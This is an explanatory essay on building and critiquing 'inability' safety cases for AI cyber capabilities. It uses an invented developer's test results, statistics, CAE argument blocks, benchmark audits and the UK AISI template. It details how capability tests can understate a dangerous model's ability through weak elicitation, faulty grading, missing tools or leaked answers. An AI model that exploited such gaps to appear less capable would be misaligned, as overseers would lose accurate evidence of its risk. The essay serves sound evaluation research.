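The invented model failed the end-to-end task in all 60 attempts, so its observed success rate is zero. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would usually produce the same result, but the developer can still work out how high the true rate could plausibly be.

Let p be the model's chance of success on one attempt. If the attempts are independent and p is the same each time, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

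(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the true rate were above 4.9%, a run of 60 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 4.9% also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95%.

An attacker can try more than once, which raises the chance of at least one success above 4.9%. For m independent attempts, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^m, which gives the following results at the bound of p = 4.9%.

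| Attempts by the attacker | Chance of at least one success if p is 4.9% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 39.3% |
| 60 | 95.0% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

The last row shows a possibility that the test result cannot rule out, not a prediction. The true success rate could be zero, but it could also be high enough that 100 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. To bring the figure for 100 attempts down to 5% by the same method, the developer would need about 5,840 failures in a row.

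Bloomfield and Rushby would split this argument between two blocks. They treat the move from "no failures in n tests" to a reliability figure as a substitution, because it uses a theory of testing to turn a measurement into a more useful claim. Working out the chance of success over 100 attempts from the chance on one is an ordinary calculation. The argument needs the same side-claims however the writer divides it between the blocks.

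### What the calculation takes for granted

Suppose the 60 attempts were 6 prompts run 10 times each. If every run of a prompt failed for the same reason, the developer has only 6 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 39.3%. If one missing tool caused all 60 failures, they count as one result and the bound is 95%. The side-claim that the attempts were independent therefore needs evidence about how the testers varied them.

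Independence matters for the attacker's attempts too, but assuming it there can cause an error in either direction. If every attempt fails for the same reason, the hundredth is no more likely to work than the first, and 99.3% is too high even when the average rate is 4.9%. A person who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

The developer also has to assume that the task is as hard in the world as it was in the test. Dong and colleagues show how much this can matter in a CAE safety case for autonomous vehicles that use machine learning. Their central measure is the probability that a classifier mislabels the next random input:

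λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in actual use. The formula weights each mistake by how often its input comes up. Like the calculation for the 60 attempts, it treats successive inputs as independent.

In an invented example, an underwater vehicle's classifier gets 0.1% of images wrong in clear water and 5% in murky water. If 90% of its images come from clear water, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. In a harbour where 80% of the images are murky, the same classifier's error rate is about 4%. The vehicle's surroundings determine which images it gets, but an attacker using an AI model can choose the targets and prompts that suit the model best, so a success rate averaged over a developer's tests may be well below the rate the attacker gets.

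Dong and colleagues use a decomposition block for a step that involves calculation. They derive targets for individual components from the target for the whole vehicle with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how component failures combine into a system failure and lets engineers calculate the probabilities. The block's side-claim is that the fault-tree study is sufficient. The block type therefore doesn't always show whether a step involves calculation.

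Finally, the calculation needs a limit on the number of attempts, because if p is above zero, enough independent attempts make a success almost certain. A developer could cap the number of requests per account, but that would be a safeguard, and an inability argument cannot rely on safeguards. The limit would have to come from the outside world. For example, a target might lock out an intruder after a few failed attempts, but the developer would need evidence that the targets it is worried about do this.

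Aircraft engineers face a similar problem, since even a tiny chance of disaster per flight adds up over the life of a fleet. The Airbus A320 series had made more than 150 million flights by 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the chance of getting through n independent flights without a critical failure:

chance of no failure = c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

Here c is the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and q is the chance that a faulty system fails on any one flight. The result never falls below c, however large n becomes. The same formula works for attacks if c is the probability that the model completely lacks the ability. If the invented developer could justify a c of 90%, and assumed that a model with the ability would succeed 4.9% of the time per attempt, the chance of a successful attack would be 9.9% after 100 attempts and would never exceed 10%.

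For aircraft, c comes largely from an assurance case about the design. The hypothetical developer has no comparable account of why its model should lack the ability, and the 60 failures can't substitute for one, because a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would still fail 60 times in a row 99.4% of the time.

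## Concretion and substitution: from a vague danger to a test task

Even 5,840 failures in a row would be evidence only about the invented developer's end-to-end task, but the developer's claim is about real attacks. Two more CAE Blocks connect what a developer can test with what it wants to claim. A concretion gives a vague term in a claim a precise meaning. A substitution replaces a claim about one object or property with a claim about another. Each of these blocks has only one subclaim, so most of the doubt is about the side-claim.

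The invented developer's argument about its 40 short tasks uses both blocks to link three claims:

1. The model gives attackers no dangerous help.
2. The model cannot lift a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
3. The model scores below 14 of 40, the apprentice's score, on the vulnerability-finding tasks.

Claim 2 supports claim 1 through a concretion, and claim 3 supports claim 2 through a substitution. (The end-to-end task needs a substitution of its own, with the same kind of side-claim.)

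### Saying what counts as dangerous

Nobody can test claim 1 as it stands, because people could disagree about whether the same piece of help was dangerous. Goemans and colleagues make claim 2 much more precise with definitions. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst or an engineer, has some technical skill but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. Each can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks on an attack.

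The concretion depends on the side-claim that help is dangerous only if it raises a technical non-expert to apprentice level. This side-claim has obvious exceptions. A model might do nothing for non-experts but raise apprentices to the next grade. It might also leave a non-expert's skill unchanged but let them launch a thousand crude attacks a week instead of ten. Goemans and colleagues recognise the problem of volume and call for research on how to account for larger or more frequent attacks. Until that research is done, the invented developer can add a claim for each exception or reword claim 1 to make it weaker.

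Google DeepMind's published inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro left this step out. It was about "severe harm" but did not define the term. Elsewhere the company had written that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms are severe. Because the claim could not be assessed without a definition, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adopted its own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

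The reviewers then cited two accidents to show that severe harm does not require stealth. The CrowdStrike update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, which is above the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm about $460 million, less than half the threshold. CrowdStrike is enough to support their argument, but Knight Capital is a counterexample only under a looser definition of severe harm than the one they chose.

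When a developer claims that a danger is absent, it is safer to define the danger too broadly than too narrowly. A definition that is too broad makes the developer rule out some harmless things as well, but one that is too narrow lets it prove its precise claim while the danger that worried people remains. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related choice. A developer could claim that its system poses no cyber risk at all, which is hard to be confident about, or that the probability of harm above a stated size is below a stated figure, which promises less but may deserve more confidence. Readers can see that the second claim is limited, but they may not notice a limit that the developer has put into its definition of "dangerous".

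### Exchanging one claim for another

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a substitution as a step in which property A of model P ensures property B of model Q. They use "model" to mean any description of a system at some level of detail, not an AI model. Usually either the property or the model stays the same. For example, engineers might show that a program meets its detailed requirements and conclude that it meets its high-level ones. The property, correctness, is the same in both claims, so they have to show that the two sets of requirements match. Engineers might also infer from thorough testing that a program contains no unreachable code. Here the model stays the same but the property changes, so they need a theory of testing to connect the two properties.

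The invented developer's substitution changes both.

| | What the invented developer measured | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Object | the model working alone on 40 set tasks, with the testers' tools | a non-expert using the model on real systems, with any tools they can get |
| Property | scores below 14 of 40 | performs below apprentice level |

The testers' tools belong in the table because the score depends on them as well as on the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a measured rate of harmful output depends on how the testers score outputs, what kind of attacker they assume and how they sample their attempts.

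The developer could replace its one large substitution with several smaller ones that each change a single thing. Similarly, DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, makes engineers write detailed requirements between the high-level requirements and the program for more critical software. For a less critical grade, it lets them go straight from one to the other. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to people having less confidence in one big leap than in two smaller steps, even if they judge every step to be deductive. Smaller steps also make it easier to see which change a piece of evidence supports.

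### When a threshold looks like a definition

The sentence "apprentice level means scoring at least 14 of 40" could belong to either block. As a concretion, it only defines the invented developer's term "apprentice level", so no evidence could prove it wrong. It becomes a prediction if it is used as a substitution, because it then means that anyone who performs at apprentice level in real attacks will also score at least 14 on these tasks.

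Imagining a counterexample helps to show which one the developer means. Suppose a non-expert, helped by an invented model that scored 10, breaks into a water company's network in a way that normally takes an apprentice's skill. The developer might admit that its threshold was wrong, which would mean the threshold was a bet. Or it might insist that this person was still below apprentice level because the model had scored only 10. The threshold would then be a definition and claim 2 would still hold, but the concretion above it would fail, because help that fell short of "apprentice level" turned out to be dangerous. The developer can therefore move the doubt from one step to the other, but no definition of the threshold removes it.

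In a general pattern from Bloomfield and colleagues, the writer replaces the claim that a system has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements, and adds a side-claim that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. "Below 14 of 40" looks like a definition because it is well-defined, but showing that it is a valid measure of apprentice-level help takes evidence about people and computers.

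The invented developer's bet also depends on a single apprentice, who scored 14. Suppose it tests four more, who score 3, 9, 17 and 22. All five count as apprentices under Goemans and colleagues' definition, which is based on experience. The median score is still 14, but the model's score of 4 is now higher than the weakest apprentice's. If the developer cautiously set its threshold at that apprentice's score, the model would be above it.

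### Which way the inference runs

The invented developer wants to argue that a model scoring below 14 cannot lift a non-expert to apprentice level. In logic, "if not X, then not Y" is equivalent to "if Y, then X". The developer's argument therefore needs this side-claim:

*Any model that could lift a technical non-expert to apprentice level would have scored at least 14 of 40 in this test, under these conditions.*

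A developer who wanted to show that its model *does* have the ability would need the converse:

*Any model that scores at least 14 of 40 in this test can lift a technical non-expert to apprentice level.*

A task can be a good test for inability without being a good test for ability, and vice versa. For example, anyone who can swim the English Channel can swim one length of a pool, so a person who can't swim one length can't swim the Channel. Swimming one length, though, is hardly any evidence that a person can swim the Channel.

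Descriptions of substitution do not always make clear which way the inference runs. Bloomfield and colleagues define substitution as moving to a claim about an "equivalent" object, and if two claims are equivalent, the inference works both ways. Goemans and colleagues say a "similar" object, which leaves the direction open. They also say that performance on proxy tasks, the test tasks that stand in for a harmful activity, is correlated with the dangerous capability. But their template sets a stricter standard than correlation can meet, because it requires that failure to reach the threshold *imply* that the danger is of no concern.

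The invented figures below show why. Each of 100 models takes two tests. Twenty of them could lift a non-expert to apprentice level, and the other 80 could not.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Able models that pass | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Unable models that pass | 1 of 80 | 14 of 80 |
| Correlation between passing and being able | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Able models among those that fail | 8 of 87 | 0 of 66 |
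| Unable models among those that pass | 1 of 13 | 14 of 34 |

Both tests have a correlation of 0.70, but they differ in the errors they make. A pass on test A is strong evidence of ability, but a developer who released every model that failed it would release eight that could give dangerous help. Test B catches all eight, but it also raises 14 false alarms. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show which test to use for an inability argument.

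Kaur measures the strength of a failed attempt to elicit harm by how much it changes the odds that the model is dangerous. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failure divides those odds by nine. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure leaves the odds unchanged. In the invented figures, failing test A divides the odds that a model has the capability by only about 2.5.

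A developer could weaken the side-claim to "nearly any model that could lift a non-expert would have scored at least 14". A score below 14 would then support only the claim that the model *probably* cannot lift a non-expert. Many benchmarks come with no side-claim. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses ideas from measurement theory to find scores that depend on "proxy chains whose validity is assumed rather than justified", and a substitution without its side-claim fits that description.

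Testing the side-claim is also awkward, as Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate with an old puzzle. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. The usual solution is a rule, named after the philosopher Jean Nicod, that only observations of ravens count as evidence. The statistician I. J. Good constructed an exception to the rule, but Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend following it when choosing evidence.

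In the invented developer's case, the "ravens" are models that can lift a non-expert to apprentice level, and the "white shoes" are weak models that fail the 40 tasks. These failures fit the side-claim, but even a large number of them would hardly support it. The developer needs to test models already known to have the ability and see whether they score at least 14. It can't do this until such models exist, but once they do, the developer of a weaker model can try the test on them. The most useful would be a model that is only just able to give the help, since a much stronger one might pass even a badly designed test.

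### Faults that hide an ability and faults that exaggerate it

The side-claim is that a model with the capability would score high on the test, so a fault in the test undermines this claim only if the fault could make such a model score low.

| Fault in the test | Effect on the model's score | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are harder than the real activity | lowers it | a dangerous model looks safe |
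| The marking software rejects correct answers | lowers it | a dangerous model looks safe |
| The model lacks a tool that attackers have | lowers it | a dangerous model looks safe |
| The tasks are easier than the real activity | raises it | a safe model looks dangerous |
| The answers have leaked | raises it | a safe model looks dangerous |

Answers leak when solutions to the test tasks appear in the model's training text. The model can then reproduce a solution without being able to work it out. If the answers to all 4 tasks that the invented model solved had leaked, it might score 0 on fresh tasks, and the developer's claim that it lacks the dangerous capability would be better supported. The same discovery would be a serious problem for a company advertising its model's skill at finding vulnerabilities.

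Leaks can sometimes undermine a claim of inability. If the apprentice had read the solutions too, 14 would be too high a mark for apprentice-level skill, and a model with that skill might score below it. False alarms can also delay a harmless model, and testers who get used to blaming leaks for high scores may throw out tasks that a model really solved.

Comparing the model with a person gives some protection against test faults that lower the score. If the 40 tasks are harder than finding flaws in real systems, the apprentice will score lower too, and a model of similar skill should still score about as well as the apprentice. The comparison does not protect against faults that affect only the model. A task might require clicking through a graphical program when the testers have given the model no way to click. Marking software might reject a correct flag because the model put it inside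 a sentence, while the apprentice typed the flag on its own. The invented developer should therefore check whether faults like these caused any of its model's 36 failures.

### Representative tasks and full elicitation

The side-claim can fail for an able model in two places. The model may be unable to do the particular tasks in the test, or it may be able to do them and still not do so on the day. The invented developer can separate these possibilities by splitting its side-claim in two:

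- **Representative tasks:** any model that could lift a technical non-expert to apprentice level is able to solve at least 14 of the 40 tasks.
- **Full elicitation:** any model that is able to solve at least 14 of the 40 tasks would have done so in this test, under these conditions.

Together they form a chain that leads to the original side-claim:

able to give the help → able to solve 14 tasks → scores at least 14 in the test

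(The last link also assumes that the testers marked the answers correctly, which is a matter for the evidence.)

Either half can be false while the other is true. The testers might bring out everything the model can do, but only on tasks in a programming language it is weak in. Or they might copy the tasks from real break-ins, but give the model a single short prompt and no way to run code. The developer's report would read "4 of 40" in both cases, so nobody could tell from the score which half was false. The first case would need a different choice of tasks, while the second would need better prompting and tools.

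Representativeness is especially hard to establish for a claim about uplift because a person and a model may together succeed where the model alone fails, as in the invented two-step attack. The developer could have non-experts attempt the tasks with the model, but Goemans and colleagues warn that this experiment may also be unrepresentative, since the volunteers may not have the same skills as real attackers or try as hard.

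"Full" elicitation only needs to match what the attacker could achieve. In the invented developer's case, the attacker is a non-expert with $1,000 and several weeks, but could use any agent software that experts have published.

A claim that a model has an ability doesn't need the half of the argument about elicitation, because if the model scores 14, its testers must have elicited enough for that score, however clumsy their prompts were.

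Lowering the threshold can ease the burden on both halves. Goemans and colleagues suggest cautious thresholds as protection against imperfect elicitation. The invented developer could replace 14 with 5, since its model scored only 4. Its side-claim would then be that any model able to lift a non-expert would have scored at least 5, which is easier to believe because it allows for an able model that scored far below its ability. However, no threshold would help if a missing tool would have held every model to zero. The developer should also choose the threshold before it sees the result, or it will be tempted to raise the threshold to fit later models, for example to 8 when the next one scores 7.

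## Evidence incorporation: what a test result establishes

The invented developer's whole argument depends on two test reports, one for the 40 short tasks and one for the end-to-end task. An evidence incorporation block connects each report to the lowest claim in its branch. The other blocks connect claims to claims, so a reviewer can assess them by thinking about the justification, but assessing an evidence step requires knowing what happened in a test. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls steps between claims a priori premises and evidence steps a posteriori premises.

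### Where the evidence came from

The side-claim of an evidence step usually concerns provenance, meaning what the testers tested and how they produced the result. For the invented developer's short tasks, the block looks like this:

- **Evidence:** the log of the model's attempts at the 40 tasks, with the marks.
- **Claim:** the model solved 4 of the 40 tasks.
- **Side-claim:** the testers ran the model that the developer will release, the marking software is sound, and the testers followed a sound procedure correctly.

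Any part of that side-claim can be false while the rest is true. If the developer trains the model further after the test, the log describes a model that nobody will use. If the marking software rejects correct answers, the model solved more than 4 tasks. A tester might also copy a few results from an earlier version instead of rerunning those tasks.

The more narrowly a claim is worded, the less its side-claim has to cover. "The marking software accepted 4 answers" is true even if the software is faulty, and "the March version solved 4 tasks" is true even if the developer releases the June version. Narrowing the lowest claim in this way can make it almost impossible to doubt, but the writer must then justify, in the step above, applying the March result to the June version.

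Bloomfield and Rushby recommend packaging test results with details of their provenance, such as the test suite, the marking method and the software versions. They suggest binding the package with a cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the files that no longer matches if anyone alters them. For a language model, the package could also include the prompts and full transcripts, so a reviewer could re-mark an answer without repeating the test.

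### Something measured and something useful

Bloomfield and Rushby's main rule for this block is that its claim should be about "something measured", such as "no failures in n tests". A separate step above it, usually a substitution, leads to a claim about "something useful", such as "the system is 99% reliable". The invented developer may therefore conclude from its log that the model solved 4 of 40 tasks. To conclude that the model cannot help an attacker, the developer also needs the substitution, with side-claims that the tasks are representative and that elicitation was full.

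The shutdown example by Barrett and colleagues lacks this separation. The claim is that the company will take its system offline within a day. The evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure, and the side-claim is that the test represents real conditions. But the test measured only what people did in a rehearsal, while the claim is about what executives will do when a shutdown costs them money. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater, that people won't follow the procedure under pressure. A complaint that somebody misread the clock during the rehearsal would challenge the same step in their diagram, although more careful timekeeping would address only that complaint.

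Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with merging the two claims with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked its Statistical Research Group in New York where to add armour to its planes. Engineers had counted the bullet holes in many damaged planes that had returned from combat.

| Section of plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
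| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| All other parts | 1.8 |

The engineers counted holes only on planes that had survived, so the holes show where a plane can take damage and still get home. The engines had few holes because planes with heavy engine damage tended not to return, and the statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting the armour where there were no holes. Going straight from the count to a useful claim would suggest armouring the fuselage, which had the most holes of the three named sections. If the count, which is about damage, is stated separately from the conclusion, which is about survival, anyone who tries to connect them has to ask which planes the engineers counted.

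Wald's inference also needs the side-claim that enemy fire hit each section roughly in proportion to its size. If gunners had mostly hit the fuselage, the low figure for engines might mean only that few bullets reached them. Bloomfield and Rushby restate the measured claim as "the fuselage is the part of the plane that can survive heaviest damage", which already contains some interpretation. A stricter version would be that the fuselages of returning planes had 1.73 holes per square foot.

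The invented developer can make its measured claim stricter in the same way, by writing that the model solved 4 of 40 tasks *with the testers' prompts and tools*. The added words make a reviewer more likely to ask about attempts an attacker would make with other prompts and tools, which the sample does not include.

### Weighing a failed test

Someone also has to judge how strongly the measured claim supports the useful one. The probability that the useful claim is true given the evidence is an unreliable measure of this support, since it can be high just because people were confident before the test. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example, with figures they admit are "plucked from the air", in which engineers test a program using a poor method of judging the results. A correct program passes 98.53% of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33.07% of the time. After a pass, the program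 is 99.49% likely to be correct, but their assumptions already made it 98.51% likely to be correct before the test.

Confirmation measures are formulas for how much a piece of evidence supports a claim, as distinct from how probable the claim is. One, by Ellery Eells, subtracts the claim's probability before the evidence from its probability afterwards, which gives less than one percentage point for the test above. Another comes from I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing:

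weight of evidence = log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) ]

Bloomfield and Rushby take C to be the useful claim, here "the model lacks the dangerous ability", and E to be the measured claim, here "the model failed the test". The top of the fraction is the chance that a model without the ability fails the test, and the bottom is the chance that a model with the ability fails it. This fraction is the change in odds that Kaur uses. If both kinds of model fail equally often, the fraction is 1 and the weight is zero.

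Suppose a model without the capability fails a hypothetical test 98% of the time. The weight of a failure as evidence depends on how often a model with the capability would also fail. The table shows this weight in base-10 logarithms.

| | Capable model fails 2% of the time | Capable model fails 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) | 0.98 / 0.02 = 49 | 0.98 / 0.30 ≈ 3.27 |
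| Weight of evidence | 1.69 | 0.51 |
| Chance that the model lacks the ability, if it was 50% before the test | 98% | 77% |
| Chance that the model lacks the ability, if it was 10% before the test | 84% | 27% |

The test report would be the same in both columns, but a developer who starts out fairly sure that its model is dangerous should still think so after the model fails the test in the right-hand column.

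Even if the test were so hard that every model without the ability failed, the weight in the right-hand column would rise only from 0.51 to 0.52. To raise it much more, the developer has to make models with the ability less likely to fail.

Because no model is known to have the ability, the invented developer has to ask experts to estimate how often that happens. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 does not explain how to obtain such an estimate or how much weight is enough. They suppose the answer depends on the system and what is at stake. Bloomfield and Rushby don't insist on numbers. They think assessors benefit just from considering the opposite case, which Good's formula makes them do because it includes the probability of the evidence if the claim were false.

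### More evidence for the same claim

The logarithm in Good's formula lets people add up the weights of separate pieces of evidence, provided that the pieces are independent once one assumes either that the claim is true or that it is false. Two failed tests of the kind in the right-hand column would then have a combined weight of about 1.03. Without independence, the second test may add almost nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, raises the probability of a claim after a first piece, E₁:

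P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁)

The right-hand side is large when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if C is also true. Suppose the invented model has failed one test of the weaker kind, which raised the chance that it lacks the ability from 50% to 77%. If the developer runs nearly the same test again, a capable model that failed the first time might fail again 95% of the time, so a second failure leaves the chance at about 77%. If the developer instead designs a different test, which a capable model would fail only 30% of the time even after failing the first, a second failure raises the chance to 91%.

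Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise looking for diverse evidence, for example by adding static analysis when software has already passed many tests. Barrett and colleagues apply this advice to a company that watches for new kinds of cyberattack by scanning criminals' chat groups and sharing intelligence with other firms' security centres. The second source adds more weight if it catches attacks that the first misses.

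Evidence can also support a claim strongly without supporting everything that follows from it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, someone draws a playing card and reports that it is an ace. This makes the card much more likely to be the ace of hearts, and by Good's measure the weight of the report for that claim is log 17, or about 1.23. If the card is the ace of hearts, it must be red. But the report has zero weight for the claim that the card is red, because half of the aces are red and so are half of all the cards.

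The same thing can happen in a safety case whose every step is deductive. The hypothetical developer's 40 tasks test only whether a model can find vulnerabilities. Suppose the developer used the results to support the claim that the model can neither find nor exploit vulnerabilities. The results might give considerable support to this combined claim, and the claim logically implies that the model cannot exploit vulnerabilities, even though nobody tested exploitation. To prevent this, Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence for each part of a combined claim.

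### Two audits of coding benchmarks

When Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence, they normally treat the measured claim as certain once they have the evidence, because the claim should only state what the evidence is. They also allow a separate estimate of the claim's probability. Two audits in 2026 suggest that AI developers often need this estimate, at least when the measured claim is that a model "solved" a certain number of tasks.

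SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a fix that must pass all of the hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems for flaws such as faulty tests and vague descriptions, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

The new audit, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One such test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected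 working fixes that used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had not asked for. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two other bugs. Another 5.1% had assorted other faults.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it as well and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two closer reviews. AI agents carried out one, with a researcher making the final judgement, and five engineers per task carried out the other.

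| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 by the agent-assisted review, 249 by the engineers |
| Faulty share of the whole set | at least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

In SWE-bench Pro, some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Any of these faults can cause a reasonable fix to fail. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. This last fault was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

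Models sometimes pass faulty tasks. The best pass rate OpenAI gives for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks faulty, which leaves 531, so the model with that score must have passed at least 56 or so faulty ones. Weak tests or memorization may explain some of these passes. In the earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included information from the project's release notes about a setting that the tests required but the description did not clearly ask for.

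OpenAI carried out both audits itself, and the findings partly excuse the failures of models it sells. But they also count against its own earlier judgement, since it created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, and it published several of the faulty tests for others to check. A bigger limitation of the first audit is that the reviewers saw only problems that o3 often failed. Such a sample will contain many tests that wrongly reject good fixes and few that wrongly accept bad ones, so the figure of 59.4% applies to those 138 problems and not to the benchmark as a whole.

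A capability-absence claim, though, depends on the model's failures, so those are the right results to check. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. The invented developer's tasks may be less prone to these faults, because checking a flag is simpler than judging whether a program works. But if the marking software wrongly rejected ten of the model's 36 failed answers, the model really solved 14, matching the apprentice's recorded score. A developer who has people re-mark those answers should also have them re-mark the apprentice's 26 failures by the same rules.

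## The UK template from top claim to test score

The invented developer's argument covers one kind of attacker and two test reports. The template by Goemans and colleagues places an argument of this kind inside a larger one that runs from "no unacceptable cyber risk" down to a test score. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes the template's argument as the one people already make implicitly whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. Writing the argument out makes it easier to find specific disagreements and to see how it might break down for future systems.

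Goemans and colleagues say they chose CAE because its visual syntax is simpler than that of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the other widely used notation, which makes it easier for newcomers to follow. They count six building blocks and two kinds of connector in GSN, but only three kinds of node in CAE. However, their own diagrams also use side-claims, defeaters and out-of-scope claims, for a total of six. They don't mention side-claims as a reason for choosing CAE, although they draw one at every level of the argument below the top.

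In the template's labels, C stands for claim, A for argument, E for evidence and D for defeater. The first digit gives the level, and an x marks a side-claim, so C3.x is the side-claim at level 3.

### From cyber risk to one kind of attacker

The top claim, O, is that the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. Goemans and colleagues treat it as out of scope and include it only to show where the cyber argument would fit. They express the limit on risk in words because nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk. They also assume that someone outside the case has weighed the system's benefits and decided how much risk is acceptable.

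Argument A0 divides total risk into domains such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The cyber claim, C1.1, is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. The rest of the template supports C1.1.

A1 decomposes cyber risk into conventional attacks (C2.1) and novel ones (C2.2). Developers can list conventional attacks and test for them, but they can't test for methods nobody has thought of. C2.2 therefore depends on evidence that the developer will monitor for new kinds of attack (E2.1), revise the safety case if any appear (E2.2) and take the system offline quickly in an emergency (E2.3). The template has no argument node between this evidence and C2.2, so the step isn't assigned to any type of block.

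As a result, only the conventional half of the template is an inability argument. The paper defines a safeguard as a technical or social mechanism for preventing, mitigating or managing the risks of deployment, and monitoring followed by withdrawal fits that definition. C2.2 could therefore hold even if the model were fully capable of a novel attack, provided the developer noticed in time and withdrew the model. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters here: the harm might come faster than anyone can respond (D2.1), and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product (D2.2). A developer that has published the model for download can't rely on E2.3 at all, because people will keep their copies.

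On the conventional side, argument A2 decomposes claim C2.1 into risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. The template's main example, C3.1, is that the model cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. By Bloomfield and Rushby's definitions, A2 also contains a concretion, because it replaces "unacceptable risk" with "uplift to a higher grade of attacker".

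Under that definition of uplift, a model cannot uplift the strongest attackers, however much it helps them. The paper has seven grades of attacker, from non-technical novice to well-resourced nation state, and a model uplifts an attacker only by raising it to a higher grade. No grade lies above the well-resourced nation state, so the invented developer could show without running a test that its model doesn't uplift one. A claim about states needs a different measure, such as how much faster they work with the model or how many more targets they can attack.

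Developers who use the template are supposed to test at least the easiest risk models. The paper's lists allow easier combinations than C3.1, because they also include non-technical novices and soft targets (anything that isn't critical infrastructure). A model might raise a novice to the next grade just by explaining how to install and run published tools. Goemans and colleagues say their risk models are illustrations. An attack by a novice on a soft target may do too little harm to count as unacceptable, but a developer that starts from C3.1 would still have to argue this.

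### From an attacker to a set of tasks

A3 replaces the claim about attackers with two claims about tests. C4.1 sets a threshold for a suite of vulnerability-finding tasks and C4.2 for a suite of exploitation tasks. The finding tasks range from locating a known flaw with a short description to discovering complex new flaws that existing tools would miss.

Goemans and colleagues' example of substitution is the move from a claim that the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities to a claim that it fails such a suite. Because A3 leads to two subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby would require two steps, first decomposing the attack into finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, then making a substitution for each part. Merging the steps means that a single side-claim, C4.x, must establish both that the two parts make up the attack and that the tests measure them.

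The wording of C4.x is also ambiguous. The tasks are adequate if failure to exceed the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. This could mean that the model has to fail only one suite, or that it has to fail both. Suppose a model finds flaws as well as an apprentice but cannot exploit them. Its developer can still make the argument on the first reading but not on the second. A developer that adopts the template should write "at least one" or "both".

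The threshold has a similar problem. Goemans and colleagues give "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline" as an example of a claim specific enough to test. A hypothetical model that solved 14 of the 40 tasks, the same number as the apprentice, would satisfy this claim. Elsewhere they ask for results showing that the attacker cannot do *as well as* a higher-grade attacker. This stricter wording fits C3.1 better because it excludes a tie.

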